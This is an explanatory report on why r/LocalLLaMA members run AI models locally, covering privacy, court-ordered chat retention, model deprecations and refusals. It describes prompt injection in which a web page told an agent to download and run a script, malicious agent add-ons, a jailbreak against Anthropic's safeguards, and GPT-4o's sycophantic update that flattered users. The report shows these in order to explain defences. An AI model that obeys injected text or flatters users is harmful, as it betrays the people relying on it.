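# The privacy and self-sovereignty case for local AI on r/LocalLLaMA

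## What r/LocalLLaMA is and why its members run models themselves

r/LocalLLaMA is a community on the discussion site Reddit whose members run AI language models on their own computers. It takes its name from LLaMA, a family of models that Meta released in February 2023, though members now discuss any model they can download. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, put it among the largest 1% of Reddit's communities as of April 2025. People who build models read it too. Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led AI work at Tesla, wrote in 2023 that he trusted more or less two evaluations of language models: the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena and the comments on r/LocalLLaMA.

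Members of r/LocalLLaMA give several reasons for running models at home, even though it takes money and patience and anyone can use a stronger model through a web page. They want to keep what they type private, and they want a model that nobody else can change, withdraw or fit with refusals they dislike. Some expect to save money, and many enjoy tinkering. A few also argue, on political grounds, that a handful of companies should not decide who gets to use AI. If these reasons are good, they are also reasons for developers to publish models that other people can run themselves.

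### How a language model came to fit on a home computer

A trained language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them to compute text. It produces text in units called tokens, each a word or part of one. Training sets the numbers and takes a data centre, but using them to produce text, which is called inference, takes far less computing power.

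Most people use a hosted model, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) stay on a company's servers. Users send text to those servers and receive answers through an app or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests, usually for a fee per token. Some developers instead release open weights, meaning they publish these numbers for anyone to download and run, often without the training data or code. Local inference is running such a model on hardware the user controls.

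Many companies run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access, so using an open-weight model can still mean sending text to somebody else's machine. *Why Local LLMs Matter* (Bauer, 2026) excludes this arrangement from its definition of "local" from the start, and much of the case for running models oneself depends on that exclusion.

At first, Meta gave the LLaMA weights only to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, somebody had put them on a file-sharing network. On 10 March 2023, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran the smaller LLaMA models on an ordinary laptop. The archive of r/LocalLLaMA that Lee and colleagues collected begins on the same day.

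Memory was the main obstacle. Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so a model with 70 billion weights fills 140 gigabytes, an example of Karpathy's that the programmer Simon Willison passes on. Quantization gets round this by storing the weights at lower precision. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values and four bits only 16, so a 4-bit version rounds every weight to one of sixteen levels, usually with a separate scale for each small block of weights. For a model with 35 billion weights the sums are:

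- at 16 bits: 35 billion × 2 bytes = 70 gigabytes
- at 4 bits: 35 billion × ½ byte = 17.5 gigabytes

The first figure is more than a gaming graphics card holds, but the second fits on a 24-gigabyte card and leaves some room for the conversation, which also takes up memory. (Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger because they also store the scales and often keep some weights at higher precision.) The compression loses some quality, and members of the subreddit put a lot of effort into measuring how much.

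Quantization also makes the model faster. To produce one token for one user, the computer has to read essentially all of the weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Karpathy, in a remark that Willison quotes, compared an A100, a data-centre chip, with a MacBook M2 laptop. The A100 can do nearly 180 times as many operations a second (1,248 trillion against 7 trillion), but it reads memory only about 19 times as fast (1,935 gigabytes a second against 100), and memory speed matters more for a single user. By those figures, the laptop could produce at most about six tokens a second from the 17.5-gigabyte model, and between one and two from the 70-gigabyte version if it had room for it. Models that use only part of their weights for each token are faster. The data centre regains much of its advantage when it serves many people at once, because one pass through the weights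 can serve all of them.

Karpathy was surprised by how fast llama.cpp ran on small computers, by his own account. A community soon formed to close the remaining gaps, with nobody in charge of the work. Lee and colleagues describe a member who released WizardVicunaLM, a model made by fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples), but lacked the hardware to make larger versions. Other members donated computing power, trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights, and shared them with everyone in quantized form. When updates to llama.cpp kept breaking people's model files, members backed a more stable file format, GGUF, and one of them split off a separate program, KoboldCpp.

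### What members say they want

Most systematic knowledge of members' motives comes from Lee and colleagues, who collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments written between 10 March 2023 and 30 January 2025. Because they could not read all of these closely, they sorted the posts with a topic model, a program that groups texts by similarity. They picked 23 topics relevant to their questions and took the posts with the most comments within those topics. After discarding threads about purely closed models, operating-system trouble and particular pieces of consumer hardware, they had 134 posts and 2,270 comments to analyse. The first author then read the threads and labelled remarks by theme. Lee and colleagues also once describe the sample as 124 posts with 14,813 comments. The figure of 2,270 may cover only the comments that were labelled.

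The motives come from 55 of the posts, the ones about openness and adoption. The other 79 concern how members build things together.

| Theme | Coded remarks | Largest group within the theme |
|---|---|---|
| Tinkering | 284 | Tools that members built (219) |
| Cost | 144 | Economies of scale (54) |
| Privacy | 129 | Sensitive data (89) |
| Censorship | 34 | Objections to censored models (26) |
| Independence | 28 | Avoiding dependence on one vendor (12) |
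| Robustness | 28 | Reliability (24) |
| Offline use | 18 | Offline use (18) |

Tinkering is by far the most common theme. Privacy, censorship, independence, robustness and offline use, the themes closest to a wish for control, total 237 together, which is still less than tinkering alone. This is evidence against seeing the subreddit as a privacy movement. But most of the tinkering remarks describe something a member made, such as a program in which a local model reads the morning's news feed and reorders it by interest. That is more a use for a model than a reason to refuse a hosted one, since the same program would work through an API. The choice of threads probably also affects the count, because fifteen of the sampled posts came from a topic whose typical thread asks what people run local models for, which invites them to list their projects.

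The numbers are counts of remarks and can't be converted into shares of members, because one person can make twenty remarks. The totals also combine remarks on opposite sides of a theme. For example, the largest group under cost includes a member's calculation that a laptop would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself against OpenAI's prices, which is an argument for the hosted model. Under privacy, 22 remarks set privacy against convenience, and one of those is a prediction that local models will stay unpopular because casual users do not care about privacy. The smaller groups under cost add up to 148 rather than 144, so small differences deserve no weight.

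Heavily commented threads may also attract the most enthusiastic and argumentative members. The sampled threads drew 5,647 people, about 9% of everyone who had commented on the subreddit in the period, and the typical participant left a single comment. One researcher did all the coding, though the team met regularly to debate it. Lee and colleagues add that Reddit leans young and male and that they had almost no information about who the members were. The study is therefore good evidence that these motives exist and recur, but weak evidence about which of them matters most and to how many people.

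It also shows that members are less devoted to local models than the subreddit's name suggests. Twenty-one remarks describe mixed use, typically a local model for anything sensitive and ChatGPT for quick, general questions. Remarks were split almost evenly, 12 to 11, on whether open models outperform proprietary ones. Other members complained that installing a local model was a nightmare compared with installing a web browser.

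All of this predates February 2025, and the models have changed a great deal since. Later evidence is thin. The digest site AI Signal listed an r/LocalLLaMA thread in April 2026 with a score of 1,264 (upvotes less downvotes) whose title described trouble with Anthropic's hosted models as "proving the importance of open weight, local models". The title and score reveal little about the comments, but they suggest that fear of a hosted model changing, a minor theme in the earlier count, can now attract wide interest. An automated summary, 0dev's *Reddit Thread Explores Why Users Choose Exclusive Local AI Models*, points to another thread in which people who use only local models explain why, and lists the familiar motives of privacy, cost and offline use.

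The Lurk Report, a newsletter, gives a slightly different picture in *local llms are ready for real work*. It describes members who now ask whether a model can replace a hosted coding agent, and whether they should let an agent that can issue commands near a real machine, but no longer ask whether a model will run at home. If that is right, the old motives have survived and members now expect more of the models. Measuring how far the balance has moved would take a second count like that of Lee and colleagues.

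### Purists and pragmatists

Members disagree about what counts as open, and this affects what they think developers owe them. Lee and colleagues divide them into purists and pragmatists.

The purists defend the term "open source", which in software means roughly that anyone may read, use, change and pass on a program's source code. They disagree about what it requires of a model. Some hold that a model is open source only if others can rebuild it, so the developer must publish the training data and training code along with the weights. One member, a researcher, complained that by this standard nothing since the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, has been replicable. Other purists go by the established licences, which never required every part of a program to be open. A game can be open source while its artwork is not, provided users may substitute their own. On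 this view weights are like the artwork, and open code for running a model is enough. A program could then count as open source AI even if its developer published no weights, which would not help someone who wants to run a model at home.

Pragmatists judge a release by what they can do with it. Hardly anyone has the computing power to retrain a large model, so most members would never use the data and code behind it. One member called the source of a language model "economically useless" and the weights far more valuable. Pragmatists judge licences the same way. Meta's licence for Llama 2 required a separate agreement only from companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users, a limit that bothers nobody on the subreddit. Pragmatists also worry that scolding companies over a definition will discourage the next release.

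The pragmatists have the stronger argument about running a model. But one member in the study complained that an OpenAI subscription gives only temporary access, and to a model whose workings, biases and limitations the subscriber does not know. Downloading the weights makes the access permanent, but the purists are right that it leaves the second problem unsolved, because it does not tell the owner what the model learned from.

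### Self-sovereignty

Several of the motives in the count, including privacy, reliability and freedom from a vendor, reflect a desire to control the tool. This report uses "self-sovereignty" to mean a person's control over the model they use, the data they give it and the machine it runs on. Lee and colleagues use the term "data and compute sovereignty" for control over where the model runs, where the data goes and how stable the system is. The two concepts overlap almost entirely, but self-sovereignty places more emphasis on the model itself, including the freedom to alter it. Some members use that freedom to make or run uncensored models, which are open-weight models modified to refuse few or no requests.

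Karpathy put the idea into a slogan, "not your weights, not your brain". The phrase probably goes back to *The Road to Autonomous Intelligence with Andrej Karpathy*, a No Priors podcast episode of 5 September 2024 in which he discussed how AI might become more closely integrated with human thinking. If a model becomes something like an extension of a person's mind, renting it from a company starts to look like renting part of that mind.

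The pattern comes from Bitcoin. "Not your keys, not your coins" warns people who leave their bitcoin with an exchange that the exchange holds the cryptographic key needed to spend it, so they own little more than a promise. Cason, in *Not Your Keys, Not Your Mind*, a talk to a Bitcoin conference in El Salvador, also applies the idea to AI and insists that it is no metaphor. But the fit is imperfect. A million people can hold the same model weights without any of them being worse off, whereas a key is valuable because nobody else has it. Weights also do nothing without a machine able to run them, while a key is enough to move the coins, so with AI, having the file matters less than being able to run it.

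### The argument behind the practice

Members mostly give their reasons one at a time, in answer to questions, and Lee and colleagues report them one at a time too. The argument below is a reconstruction, and no member quoted in the study states all of it.

1. Whoever runs a model can read what users send to it, change the model and cut users off.
2. People who run the weights on their own hardware remove that power over themselves.
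3. Individuals can afford models that are good enough for their purposes.
4. If many people run models themselves, no company controls access to AI.

Therefore it matters that developers publish weights, even when they publish neither the training data nor the code.

The first premise concerns what a company could do, regardless of what it does. A provider that follows an excellent privacy policy can still change a model's behaviour without telling users (a silent update) or announce that it will withdraw the model from service (a deprecation). Members who complain of broken workflows have experienced silent updates. The premise is therefore nearly undeniable, and the interesting dispute is over how much people should worry about a power that a company has not used.

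The difference between local inference and open weights matters again for Premise 2. A customer who rents an open-weight model from a hosting company can move to another host if the first one drops it, because the weights are public. This gives the customer some protection against losing access, but the host can still read what they send. Only running the model at home is meant to protect against both.

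Whether the third premise holds depends on its qualification, "for their purposes". In twenty-six of the coded remarks, members say that small models are good enough, and one member's example was the modest task of sorting and reformatting text. The premise may be true for someone with a folder of private letters to sort but false for someone who wants the best available model for programming or mathematics.

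The fourth premise, which concerns society rather than individual users like the first three, has the least support. Lee and colleagues put only nine remarks under democratization, one of them from a member who called it a nightmare to imagine a world with OpenAI's models and no alternatives. They cite earlier researchers who found that open releases seldom spread profits or decision-making power, and they describe open models more as "tools for autonomy under constraint" than as a means of democratizing AI. The premise may also be stronger than it needs to be. If people could easily leave a hosted model, its owner would have reason to treat them well even if few ever left. But the people on r/LocalLLaMA depend on others to keep training the models that everybody downloads.

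A reader can reject the fourth premise and keep the other three. Those give individuals a reason to want the weights, which is weaker than a reason for the public to want them published. The difference matters because a developer cannot recall the weights once other people have copies. Members tend to count this in favour of open weights, since nobody can take the model away from them. But nobody can take it away from a person who wants it for running scams either, and none of the four premises concerns that person's victims.

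## Privacy: who can see what a user types

Privacy concerns who sees a user's information in normal operation, including people with authorized access, while security concerns who can break in. A company can secure its servers well and still read what its customers type. Moving from a hosted model to a local one can improve a person's privacy but weaken their security, because few people protect a laptop as well as a large company protects a data centre.

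Members of r/LocalLLaMA who discuss privacy and self-sovereignty are mostly concerned with privacy. Lee and colleagues quote one member who worked on a tool that lets patients talk through their feelings when no therapist is free, and who needed a local model to protect them. Another found a local model easier than "getting a BAA for HIPAA compliance". HIPAA is the American health-privacy law, and a BAA (business associate agreement) is the contract a clinic generally needs before an outside company handles its patients' records. A clinic that runs the model on its own machines doesn't need that contract, because no outside company is involved, but it must still secure those machines. A third member did not want to send code and documents to an American company that was getting rich off them.

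### One case note by two routes

Suppose a therapist pastes a case note into a hosted chatbot and asks for a summary. The note starts on the therapist's computer, where malware or anyone who knows the password can read it. It crosses the internet encrypted, and the provider's servers decrypt it so the model can process it. The provider then usually stores the note and the summary so the therapist can return to them. The provider's rules then determine who may read the note, unless someone has the power to override them.

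OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) sets out the data rules for its products that year. When a consumer deleted a chat, OpenAI removed it from the account at once and from its systems within 30 days, unless it had legal or security reasons to keep it. OpenAI could use consumers' chats to improve ChatGPT unless they changed a setting, but it did not train on business customers' data by default. It normally kept API logs for 30 days, or not at all for business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement. A therapist with a personal subscription therefore had much weaker protection than a hospital with a contract, even if both used the same model.

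A model trained on what users type can memorise that text and later reproduce it. *Qualitative Coding Analysis through Open-Source Large Language Models* (Ngo, Nguyen Van and colleagues, 2026) lists this risk among the reasons researchers hesitate to give confidential interviews to commercial models.

With a local model, the note goes from one program to another on the same computer, and no provider receives it. A copy probably remains in the chat history on the disk, and perhaps in a cloud backup. A court can still order the therapist to produce records, but the therapist will know about the order and can contest it.

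| Who might get the note | Hosted, consumer account | Hosted, zero-retention API | Local model, no network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's staff and contractors | Can read stored chats, within the provider's rules | Have no stored copy to read | Never receive it |
| Training sets | May include it unless the user opts out | Exclude it by default | Include it only if the owner trains on it |
| Courts | Can make the provider keep it or hand it over | Find little at the provider | Can make the owner hand it over |
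| Intruders | Can attack the provider or the user's computer | Can attack either, but find no archive at the provider | Can attack the user's computer |

Privacy in the two hosted columns depends on the provider keeping its promises, which a customer can't check from outside. How many people read consumer chats is in dispute. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action whose plaintiffs allege that outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent. Users may well have agreed to more than they remember. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI, defending a privacy suit in August 2026, argued that the plaintiff had accepted terms allowing the company to disclose prompts to third parties.

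### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles, and other publishers joined. In January 2025 the publishers asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang to make OpenAI preserve all its output logs. She refused, but asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May OpenAI had not assured her that it would. On 13 May her order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on, even when a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

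OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she declined within days. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein also left the order in place. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

The order covered every personal ChatGPT plan (Free, Plus and Pro), the Team plan, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu, the versions for large organisations and universities.

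OpenAI's ongoing duty under the preservation order ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved on 9 October. Under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to web domains the publishers had named. In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025) interpret the change as a move from blanket to targeted preservation.

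OpenAI described the remaining data as chats from April to September 2025. The period starts before the order, probably because chats that users deleted in April were still in their 30-day waiting period. Only a small legal and security team could open the chats, and OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would not turn them over to anyone "at this time".

The publishers also wanted a sample of ordinary chats that users had not deleted. They first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). The demand was later reduced to 20 million, drawn at random from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. On 5 January 2026, Judge Stein upheld Wang's orders requiring OpenAI to give the publishers all 20 million with identifying details removed,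 according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). He also rejected the argument that this would invade users' privacy, ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports.

OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, so the sample is about a thousandth of them or less. Only the publishers' outside lawyers and technical consultants may read it, and they may not make it public. The risk to most users was small, but no setting in a consumer account would have removed it once the chat was in the logs.

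Removing names does little to protect the patient in a case note, because their job, divorce and diagnosis may identify them to anyone who knows them. Removing more detail makes the logs less useful as evidence. In the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, Sizov (2026) writes that OpenAI delivered a sample in December 2025 so heavily redacted that the court reportedly called it unusable. The publishers also allege that before the lawsuit OpenAI had assembled about 78 million anonymised conversations for its own study of infringement. They asked for sanctions in July 2026, claiming that the company hid and destroyed evidence, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026).

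People other than copyright lawyers might also want someone's chats. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) warns that conversations about health or legal worries can feel private and still become evidence. The members' case is solid here, because OpenAI can't hand over a note it never received, even under a court order.

### Leaks from a local setup

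A local model keeps a prompt private only if nothing else on the computer sends it out. The first risk is the server program that usually runs the model, such as llama-server from the llama.cpp project. It normally accepts requests only from software on the same machine. An owner who wants to use the model from a phone can open the server to the home network, and a mistake in the settings can open it to the whole internet. Strangers can then use the owner's hardware and, if the server is connected to documents or saved chats, may be able to read those too.

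*MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes a more careful design for Munin, a self-hosted assistant that answers questions using a research group's own papers. The machine holding the papers accepts no incoming connections and instead opens an outgoing tunnel to the chat page. A group can host that page elsewhere, but then its questions pass through somebody else's server again.

Model files are another risk. Some older file formats can carry code along with the weights, and that code runs when a program opens the file. GGUF, the format most members use, stores only data, though a malformed file can still exploit a bug in the program that reads it. Lee and colleagues' sample of threads includes a security advisory about GGUF and a warning about malicious files. One member in those threads would trust downloads from established sites such as Hugging Face but not "a random torrent".

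The software around the model may also send usage statistics or crash reports, called telemetry, to its maker. Some local apps list hosted models in the same menu as local ones, and a prompt to a hosted model leaves the machine as it would from any website. Because local servers imitate the hosted companies' APIs, a single address in the settings can determine where the text goes. Users can check whether a model is running locally by disconnecting from the internet and seeing if it still answers. This test does not catch telemetry that the program holds until the connection returns, so permanently blocking the program with a firewall is safer.

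Few people will do this, and the rest have to trust the software. Ngo and colleagues gave an on-device tool to four researchers, whose ratings of its security clustered around the middle of a five-point scale. One said that users cannot know whether an open-source model contains malicious code that takes their data. Four people are too few to show how common this worry is, but it is reasonable, and Ngo and colleagues recommend that such tools display whether they are making any network calls.

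Web search is harder to give up, because a model knows nothing from after its training. Members have built add-ons that let a local model look things up, but the search engine receives every query. If the therapist's model searches for a rare diagnosis together with a drug and a town, the query reveals much of the note. Fischer and colleagues found that cutting off all outside access lowered Munin's accuracy on 199 questions about scientific literature by between 0.17 and 0.21, or roughly one question in five. Even so, two of the three models they tested beat the published score of PaperQA2, an earlier research assistant. A therapist who only wants a summary loses nothing by staying offline, because the information is already in the note.

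Having a local model may also affect how freely people share. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) reuses answers from a survey by Zufferey and colleagues, who asked people in several countries what they tell chatbots. One respondent ran a local model alongside services such as ChatGPT and disliked online companies asking for personal information, yet often shared names, email addresses or similar identifiers with "a chatbot". This was sensible if the identifiers went to the local model, but if they went to ChatGPT, having a local model did not protect them. The survey question does not distinguish between local and online chatbots, so even a higher rate of sharing among people with local models would not show that they were careless.

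### When the model can act

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks such as reading files, searching the web or sending messages, so it can send private text elsewhere. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, set out to build an agent he could trust with his own data. Buterin (2026), *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, lists several dangers besides prompts reaching a remote model, including search queries that leak private information, accidents, and hostile text that takes control of the model.

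Hostile text works because a model can't reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from instructions in a web page or email it reads. Buterin cites a demonstration in which researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer asked OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, to summarise web pages, one of which contained an instruction to download and run a script. He also quotes a finding that about 15% of the "skills" (add-on instructions for agents) that one group had seen contained malicious instructions. Running the model at home doesn't stop this, because the attack is in the text the model reads.

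Buterin limits what the agent can do. He runs Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 35 billion weights, on a laptop with a 24-gigabyte graphics card, where it produces about 90 tokens a second. He does most of his work with it inside a sandbox, which shows programs one folder and whatever else he chooses to allow. A separate program controls his email and his account on the messaging app Signal. The agent can use it to read messages and write to Buterin, but he must approve a message to anyone else before the program sends it. He recommends the same arrangement for cryptocurrency payments, perhaps with up to $100 a day allowed without approval. When he tried to get the model to send a scam email as a test, it refused once and warned him the second time. He still wants the approval step because a cleverer attack might get past the model.

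The approval window covers messages, but an agent that can read mail and also search the web could put a secret into a search query. Buterin suggests letting only processes without internet access read private messages, though he presents this as a possible extension, not something he has built. He also warns readers not to copy his setup and assume it is secure.

Even he does not keep everything local. When Qwen repeatedly failed at a difficult cryptographic programming problem, he gave it to Anthropic's Claude, which solved it on the first attempt. He finds laptop models good enough for bounded tasks such as transcription, translation and summaries, but far from good enough for much of his programming and intellectual work. This division suits the therapist, whose task is one of the bounded ones, but it suits a company with secret code much less well, because the work the company most wants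 to hide may need the strongest model.

For people who cannot afford a suitable laptop, Buterin recommends buying a computer with friends and connecting to it remotely. Sharing is cheaper, but the machine has to accept outside connections, and whoever administers it may be able to read everyone's prompts, as with a hosting company.

### Hosting that hides data from the host

Confidential computing is another way to keep prompts private. The model stays in a data centre but runs inside a trusted execution environment, hardware that hides a program's memory from the company operating the machine. Before sending a prompt, the user's software requests an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware of which program it is running. If the signature is valid and the program is one that keeps no logs, the software encrypts the prompt so that only that program can read it. The program decrypts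 the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer.

Graphics chips with this feature are already on the market. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes work on encrypted chat between a user's computer and confidential Nvidia chips available through Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it was developing encryption on the user's device to make chats unreadable even to OpenAI. Such encryption can protect stored chats, but the model must still process readable text somewhere, so privacy also depends on the hardware that runs the model.

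The user still has to trust the chip's maker, which designed the hardware and vouches for its signatures. Someone must also inspect the program, because an attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is harmless, and the user's software must actually check the signature. Buterin notes that people break these environments "all the time", though he thinks they still greatly reduce leaks. They also don't hide who sent a prompt or when, so he proposes anonymous payment and routing. A stronger method, fully homomorphic encryption, computes on data without decrypting it. By his account, it is still so slow that anyone who could afford to run a model that way could afford to run the same model at home.

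For the therapist, a well-run confidential service might be safer than a badly configured laptop. Such a service also weakens the privacy argument for open weights, because a company could offer it without publishing its model. The user's conversations would be private, but the company could still change or withdraw the model.

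## Control: a model that no one else can change or withdraw

A company that cannot read its customers' prompts still decides which model answers them. It can alter the model without telling anyone, retire it, refuse to serve a customer, and choose which requests the model turns down. Members of r/LocalLLaMA complained about all of this before February 2025, when the threads collected by Lee and colleagues end. The cases below all happened later, so they did not cause the members' fears but can help us judge whether those fears were justified.

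### Changing a model without notice

One early ChatGPT user in the study complained that OpenAI had broken their workflows "countless times", because prompts that had mostly worked began to give wrong results or none. Another member got wildly different answers to the same prompt from an API. Such differences don't prove that the model changed, because a language model usually picks each token partly at random from the likely candidates. Even an unaltered model running at home can answer the same prompt in several ways.

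On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, without announcing the change because it expected the effect to be subtle. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users in a small trial liked it. On 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day, and it promised to announce even subtle changes in future.

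The members' complaint was fair, but people who run local models give up automatic repairs like OpenAI's, which reached everyone within days. If they download a flawed model, they keep the flaw until they notice it and replace the file.

A hosted model can also behave differently when its weights have not changed. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained for six weeks that it had got worse. Many suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power for newer models, which the company denied, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the cause was three changes to the product around the model. One came on 4 March, when Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering, because long pauses made the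 program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April. These users needed control of the settings around the model, which open weights alone would not have given them. People who run a model at home have that control, as long as they keep an eye on updates to their own software.

The API did not change during those six weeks, and developers who use an API can also protect themselves by requesting a dated version of a model. A developer who asks OpenAI for "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" should get the model as it stood on that date. The name "chat-latest" points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI moved it to a newer one on 7 October 2026. Dated versions resolve most of the complaint for developers, but not for people who use the app. Developers must still trust the company not to change a dated version, whereas the owner of a model file can check that it hasn't changed by computing a checksum,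 a short code that changes if any part of the file does.

Unnoticed changes to a model matter a good deal in research. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 students to a human interviewer or a local model with about 7 billion weights. They chose a local model partly because a hosted one might change midway through the study, making later interviews differ from earlier ones for reasons nobody could see. The model asked more than twice as many questions per interview as the humans and drew out about 65% more text. The researchers detected no difference in how specific the answers were, though a study this small could have missed one. On the first day the model malfunctioned and repeated questions, so they discarded its four interviews from that day. Fixed weights did not make the system reliable, but the researchers decided when to revise it and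 knew which interviews came before the revision.

### Retiring a model

Nine of the remarks that Lee and colleagues coded are about permanent ownership, including the complaint that a subscription buys only temporary access. GPT-4o later became the best-known example of temporary access.

OpenAI began removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, as it rolled out GPT-5, and old conversations reopened in the new model. Willison (2025) wrote in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was "no deprecation period at all". He quoted a Reddit user who relied on the old model for creative collaboration, role-play and "emotional nuance". On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. On 12 August he promised "plenty of notice" before any later withdrawal.

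OpenAI ended up giving 15 days' notice. On 29 January 2026, it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could use it inside custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks) until 3 April.

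API customers kept the model for longer. OpenAI promises them at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. It gave exactly six months' notice for GPT-5. But on 14 October 2026 it announced that two dated versions of GPT-4o would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027, and it published no reason for the shorter notice. A customer started a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about a shutdown "without required notice". When OpenAI retires a model, customers also lose any versions they have fine-tuned from it.

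Companies retire models partly because each one they keep available ties up hardware. OpenAI said that retiring old models lets it concentrate on those most people use. It had also acknowledged in 2025 that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, so some of the people most upset at losing the model may have been people it served badly. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, called the issue ethically complicated. Someone who already relies on a model for advice can also be hurt when it disappears without warning.

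In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases such as a legal requirement. This would allow Anthropic to bring back an old model. But only the company can access the stored weights, so customers can't use a withdrawn model until Anthropic runs it on its servers again.

OpenAI comes closer to keeping access open. It says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, but they have to ask its sales team, so the option probably suits large companies better than individuals. By September 2026, some OpenAI customers were discussing the remedy r/LocalLLaMA would recommend, in a forum thread about asking the company to publish the weights of its video model, Sora 2, before shutting it down.

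### Cutting off customers

The members rarely mention being refused service. Lee and colleagues have no category for it, and the closest one, avoiding dependence on a single vendor, is small. Events in June 2026 gave more reason to worry about it.

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June: Claude Fable 5 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for a few trusted partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company disabled both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government's letter did not specify the security concern. Anthropic understood it to be a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards,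 and argued that this one was narrow and exposed only minor, already known software flaws.

The government lifted the order on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order did not cover American customers, but they too had lost the model for nearly three weeks because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

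A model on somebody's own disk would have kept working throughout, but it would not have been Fable 5, because Anthropic does not publish that model's weights. Customers could also still use Anthropic's other models, which the order did not cover. So for most people in June, a local model was no substitute for what they had lost. A local model would be more useful if a company withdrew all its models from a country or a profession. People who fear that have reason to keep one ready, even if they seldom use it.

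### Deciding what a model refuses

Members object most sharply to refusals. They call the safety filters of hosted models "paternalistic", and one compared a model limited for safety's sake to a dull knife. They want to set their own standards, and many turn to uncensored models, for uses that include horror stories and erotic role-play. Of 42 coded remarks on role-play, 24 defend it, including one from a woman who prefers it to pornography. Seven are against it, mostly because the models do it badly, though one member warned that relying on it could warp a person's view of other people. Another member argued that blocking sexual content makes a model reason worse, but the study does not test this opinion.

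The companies concede part of the complaint. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it said it was still working on "unnecessary refusals" and preachy responses in ChatGPT. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block anything that looks like dangerous hacking, and it sets them with a margin for error so that someone who gets slightly past them will usually reach only harmless material. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. To resolve the dispute in June, it added a classifier that blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases but also flags more innocent requests during routine coding and debugging. When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, the user is told and gets an answer from an older model.

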